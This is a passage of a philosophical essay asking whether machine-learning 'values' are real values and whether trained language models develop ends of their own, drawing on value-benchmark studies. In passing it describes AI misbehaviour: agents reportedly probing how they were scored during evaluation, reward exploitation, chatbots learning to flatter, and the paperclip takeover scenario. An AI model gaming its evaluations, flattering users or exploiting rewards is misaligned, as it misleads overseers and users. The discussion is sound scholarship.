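One objection is that value in machine learning shares only a name with value in ethics. This is largely right for value functions, since programs would behave the same if programmers called them "reward forecasts". But Roff argues that reinforcement learning as a whole has the same logic as hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce as much pleasure as possible. She says that in both, an agent uses an immediate signal, reward or pleasure, to find the action with the best consequences, and that one theory is "merely the mathematical representation of the logic of the other".

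Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism both judge actions by an expected total, but the rewards in reinforcement learning need not measure anyone's pleasure. A designer can reward a robot for collecting cans or penalise it for lying. Reinforcement learning also leaves open whose good counts. Suppose a robot gains 3 by pushing ahead of another robot in the queue for a charger, and the other loses 5. If each robot receives only its own reward, it will push in. If both receive the combined reward, pushing in is worth −2 and the robot will wait. Both designs use reinforcement learning, but only the second resembles utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally. Knowing the ethical distinction between self-interest and the general good helps a designer notice this choice.

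Another complaint is that axiology organizes the questions without answering them. Pollock makes a version of it, writing that an appeal to objective goods is no help unless someone explains how an agent could learn about them. No theory of value shows that efficiency should count twice as much as sustainability. Even so, knowing what a decision depends on can be useful. Suppose a man with dementia, whose wife died years ago, asks his care robot where she is. Telling him that she has gone shopping may keep him happy. If only pleasure has final value, the robot should probably tell him that. If knowing the truth also has final value, that value has to be weighed against his distress. Axiologists have not settled which view is right, but the family and the designer can at least see what they disagree about. A robot built to maximize a score for the patient's mood would have settled the matter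 without them.

Engineers can also reach many of these distinctions without philosophers. Ng and colleagues proved that their bonuses were harmless without using a theory of final value. Noriega and Plaza developed their own procedure, in which designers choose values, build them into a system and assess the result. They took their assumptions about values mainly from psychology. But they leave open whether different values are commensurable and how to build systems on other theories of value, and philosophers have long worked on the first question.

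That work could save an engineer some trouble with the booking program. Pareto dominance leaves many pairs of options unranked, but it does not show whether the program lacks information or the owner's values do not rank the options. An engineer who assumes that the owner always has a hidden ranking will build a program that keeps asking which holiday she prefers. If the holidays are on a par, more questions will not help, and the program should show her both and let her decide.

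## Whether trained AI models come to have values of their own

Training improves a system by its designers' standard, but it may also give the system ends of its own, which it seeks or protects when nobody is scoring it. This section is mainly about such ends, though "values" can mean other things in the debate about AI models. If training produces them, the internal and external views are closer than they appear, because a standard outside the agent would have created one inside it. There is a precedent in natural selection, which has no aims but produced animals that want food.

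The debate is mostly about large language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, then usually adjust them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes them more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. After that, the models' connection weights normally stay fixed.

If a chess program kept taking pieces after it stopped being rewarded for them, that would be one sign that capturing had become an end in itself for the program. This test is too easy for a language model, which receives no reward in use, so all its tendencies persist without one, even trivial ones such as overusing a phrase. A more demanding test is whether the model finds a new way to bring about a result when the usual way fails.

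### Preferences absorbed from text

Heylighen argues that current AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values. People's values affect what they write, so a model that learns to predict their texts also learns patterns that reflect those values. If a prompt reads "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". It does not score each possible continuation for morality, because the immoral ones were already improbable.

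Heylighen argues that an organism's values come from its need to keep itself alive, and that a language model has no such need. If a data centre loses power, the model stops and does nothing to restore it. A hostile prompt may lead the model to write that it feels anxious, but if the user deletes the conversation, no trace of the upset remains. The model can set intermediate goals, but only to serve a goal that a user has given it. Heylighen adds that developers and users select AI for its usefulness, which favours flattery over a desire for power.

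Yet selection for usefulness might produce goals, as natural selection did. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error found in natural selection. So training that favours pleasing answers might produce a system that seeks approval. He could reply that approval is not good for the model because it does not help the model continue to exist. But a system might pursue something that does not benefit it.

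Heylighen also rejects a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything into paperclips, including people. Heylighen argues that a language model would choose each step of its plan because it was plausible in context, and that using people as raw material would never be plausible. He also thinks that a machine that really judged everything by one utility function could not act intelligently, because it would have too much to calculate. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. In his view, only an agent whose learned values rule out nearly all the options in advance can cope with so many.

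These figures rule out exhaustive search but not a single overriding goal. A chess program examines a tiny fraction of the possible games and still plays to win. The argument from plausibility also depends on what the model has learned to find plausible. Its training texts include crime novels and propaganda, and to predict them well it has to predict murderous actions for a murderer. Reinforcement learning can then make an unusual step more likely if that step raises the score. METR reported that agents under evaluation had tried to find out how they were being scored. This could have been an intermediate goal of the kind Heylighen allows, or it could have come from a more general tendency to seek high scores that training had produced.

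### Values that depend on persistence

In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Page (2026) makes a related argument that does not require a living body. He proposes six computations that any adaptive system, from an amoeba to a mammal, must perform. One of them, Valence, rates what the system encounters as good or bad for the system's own persistence. Page argues that current AI models lack Valence because their ratings come from engineers, human preference data and reward models (programs trained to predict people's ratings). A model can therefore be well aligned, meaning that it conforms to human goals, without evaluating anything on its own account.

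According to Page, a system has something at stake only if it must actively maintain the conditions that let it function, and could fail to do so. A thermostat does not qualify, because it can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees and still work as a thermostat, and someone can change its setting without harming it. A cell that fails to maintain its membrane, by contrast, stops being a working cell.

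Unlike the enactive theorists, Page holds that a machine would not have to produce its own body. It would only need to perform the right computations under conditions in which its functioning really depended on them. As evidence that this is possible, he cites 2016 work by Lewis and Cañamero in which internal variables related to survival, rather than external rewards, drove robots' behaviour.

It can be hard to tell whether a machine meets this condition. Suppose the can-collecting robot has to hand in cans to get electricity, and loses its program if its battery runs flat, so it can keep working only by collecting cans. Page requires the conditions of a system's functioning to be more than a designer's stipulation, and this robot's designer could start giving it free electricity tomorrow. But the robot's need for electricity is real even though the designer decides how the robot gets it,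 just as a zoo animal's need for food is real even though a zookeeper decides how the animal is fed.

Page suggests that AI systems may exploit flaws in their rewards so often because they lack Valence, but accepts that each of these failures also has an established engineering explanation. The rats in Olds and Milner's experiment give reason to doubt Page's suggestion, since their own survival was at stake and they still exploited their reward.

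Persistence also seems too narrow a basis for values. A parent who runs into a burning house to save a child acts on a value of her own, even though it may kill her. One could reply that persistence explains only how creatures came to value things, and that they can now value things that do not help them persist. But if values do not have to serve the purpose that gave rise to them, it is less clear why a system with a different origin, such as training, could not have them.

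### Values as rankings and values by design

Some philosophers define values by their function. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) takes its definition from Joseph Pitt, who thinks technology is always neutral. For Pitt, a value is an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. Someone who holds a value therefore ranks states of affairs and is moved to act on the ranking. For example, an honest customer who cannot afford a book ranks leaving without it above stealing it, and acts on that ranking even when nobody is watching.

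Pitt concludes that a bridge has no values, because it makes no decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that artificial agents do make decisions. A share-trading agent, for example, could trade honestly, or it could place large orders and then cancel them to mislead other traders. Swoboda and Lauwaert also report evidence that agents in text-based games behaved more ethically when given either an "artificial conscience" or prompts about ethics.

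This is a good argument against the claim that all technology is neutral, but a weaker one for the claim that machines have ends of their own. If an agent behaves honestly only while a prompt makes it do so, it resembles a thermostat that someone else sets. Swoboda and Lauwaert also say that decisions presuppose a ranking of options, but Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves, selects an action without ranking anything. Even when a machine does rank its options, what Pitt calls "endorsement" may require more than ranking.

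Another account in the philosophy of technology requires less of the machine. A device embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and their design makes it do so when people use it properly. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody its user's well-being, even if its makers intended it to. An artificial agent can lose an embodied value if it adapts so that it no longer serves that value.

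| | Ranks options and acts on the ranking | Serves a value because of its design | Has its own persistence at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that swims towards sugar | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Chatbot successfully trained to be honest | Arguably | Yes | No |

The design account is useful for checking whether a product lives up to its maker's promises, but it is a poor guide to whether the product has ends of its own. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be polite, and it also learns to flatter people, which nobody intended. On the design account, the chatbot embodies politeness but not flattery. Yet flattery is the better candidate for an end of the chatbot's own, because its designers did not choose it. To count as an end, flattery would also have to be something the chatbot pursues by different means, not just a style of writing.

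### Learning a value or something that accompanies it

A learner may pick up something that merely accompanied the value its teachers intended. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models generalise from a person's choices. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain her treatment options at length, and who all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that understood her reasons would recommend any doctor who explained things well, while one that relied on the coincidence would recommend only family doctors.

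The experiment combined moral and social values, such as avoiding harm or respecting tradition, with superficial features, such as formal or informal language. In a typical set of examples, a user always preferred an option that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The test question then swapped the styles, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose based on the value or the style. For each of 400 such combinations, the researchers gave nine models 5, 20 or 40 examples followed by one of ten test questions, for a total of 12,000 questions per model.

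The models followed the underlying value 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the rate to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The models were from the GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 generations, so current ones may do better.

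The low rate is partly a matter of interpretation, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and some users do care about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict from the value. But the models' poor results after explicit instructions are harder to explain this way. The models seem to struggle mainly with working out which value the examples share, since they did well on a separate task that specified which values were involved. People correctly predicted the user's choice in 91 per cent of 200 trials, but they also knew the user's value beforehand, so their score is not a fair comparison.

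This benchmark is only indirect evidence about training, because it measures how models infer someone else's values from examples in the prompt, which do not change the models' weights. If training generalises in a similar way, a model rewarded for answers that are both honest and confident might come to favour confidence, and so follow a standard that nobody chose for it.

### What agents do when values conflict

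*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models' own tendencies by having them act in simulated settings instead of only answering questions. Each of the 4,335 tasks required the model to use software tools and involved an unstated conflict between two values. The values came from 28 sets that psychologists use to describe people. Another language model judged each run, using a scoring guide that psychologists had checked.

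The guide listed behaviours that would express each value, and the judge gave each behaviour 0, 1 or 2. If y is the score for a behaviour, w its weight in the guide and R the top of the scale, the model's score for a value on one task is

A = R × (sum of w × y) / (2 × sum of w).

If two equally weighted behaviours score 2 and 1, A is three quarters of the maximum. The researchers averaged these scores over all tasks involving the value.

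The 14 models were much alike. On five moral values, they averaged 8.01 for loyalty, 6.35 for care, 6.11 for fairness, 5.25 for authority and 5.04 for purity. The exceptions included Grok 4.20, which put authority first with a score of 7.80, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored only 2.09 for authority. The researchers also ranked 14 everyday values by which ones each model favoured when they conflicted, and privacy came last or second to last for 13 of the 14 models.

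Shared training texts could explain the resemblance between the models, which would fit Heylighen's account, but Dong and colleagues do not explore its causes. The tasks may also contribute, since every model would score higher on loyalty if the tasks made loyalty easier to show than purity. Differences between models on the same tasks are better evidence about the models themselves.

The researchers then ran three of the models in different harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. Changing only the harness often changed the scores as much as switching to another developer's model.

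| Model and trait | Basic harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, discomfort with ambiguity | 4.08 | 8.48 (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4, closed-mindedness | 5.96 | 3.29 (Codex) |
| Kimi K2.5, closed-mindedness | 4.18 | 7.67 (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, preference for predictability | 8.13 | 4.63 (OpenClaw) |

Codex made GPT-5.4 less closed-minded and Kimi K2.5 more so, so the effect of a harness is not a fixed amount that can be added to any model's usual score. When Dong and colleagues turned the same items into multiple-choice questions, the models' answers suggested different priorities from their actions. They also offer a theorem that the profiles from answers and from actions match for every input only if the two ways of testing always produce the same distribution of behaviour. This is true almost by definition, so the evidence that the profiles differ has to come from the experiment.

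Finally, the researchers tried to change the models' priorities by giving each of the three models a new order for the five moral values, very different from its usual one. With an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the requested position. With a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7 when each model used the harness that worked best for it. With Codex, GPT-5.4 adopted the requested order exactly.

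People also show different priorities at work and at home, so a model whose priorities depend on context may still have values. But an agent with ends of its own should protect them to some extent, and GPT-5.4 readily replaced its usual order of priorities when instructed to. The other two models followed the new order less completely. They may have had some attachment to the old order, but they may equally have failed to apply the instructions, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

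### What consistent choices can show

To rank a model's values, Dong and colleagues gave each value a strength, θ, chosen to fit the results of its conflicts with other values. In this method, the probability that the model favours value v over value u is

θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ).

Suppose a model favours care over fairness three times out of four, and fairness over purity three times out of four. Strengths of 9 for care, 3 for fairness and 1 for purity fit both results, and imply that the model will favour care over purity nine times out of ten. If it does so only half the time, no strengths will fit all three results. A good fit is therefore a finding about the model's choices, since they could have failed to fit.

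Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. The functions fit larger models' answers better. To support a claim about lasting values, such a function would also have to predict what a model chooses when the question is reworded and what it does when it has to act. The contrast between answers and actions in Dong and colleagues' tests is a reason not to assume that it would.

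Even a function that passed these tests would not show how the model makes its choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem specifies which preferences a utility function can describe, not what produces them. For example, two programs might choose between pairs drawn from 1,000 outcomes. One stores a score for each outcome and picks the higher. The other stores an answer for each of the 499,500 possible pairs. If the answers agree with the scores, both programs make identical choices and the same utility function fits them, but only the first program uses it to choose.

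An engineer could tell the two programs apart by changing them. Changing one score in the first program can alter its choice in up to 999 pairs, while changing one answer in the second alters its choice in only one. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by finding an internal signal that tracks the fitted utilities, changing it, and checking whether the model's choices change to match in situations they had not used to find the signal. They would need to change the signal because it might have another function, like the neuron in Rohde and Di Paolo's robot that tracked success but helped with steering.

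Even a model that consulted an internal ranking when it acted would not be learning from that ranking. While its weights are fixed, its preferences don't change it, and during training the changes came from prediction errors and people's ratings. That would change if a developer used the model's own judgments to score the answers used to train it or its successor. Its learned preferences would then act as a critic, and if it had learned to favour confidence over honesty, the next round of training would strengthen that preference.
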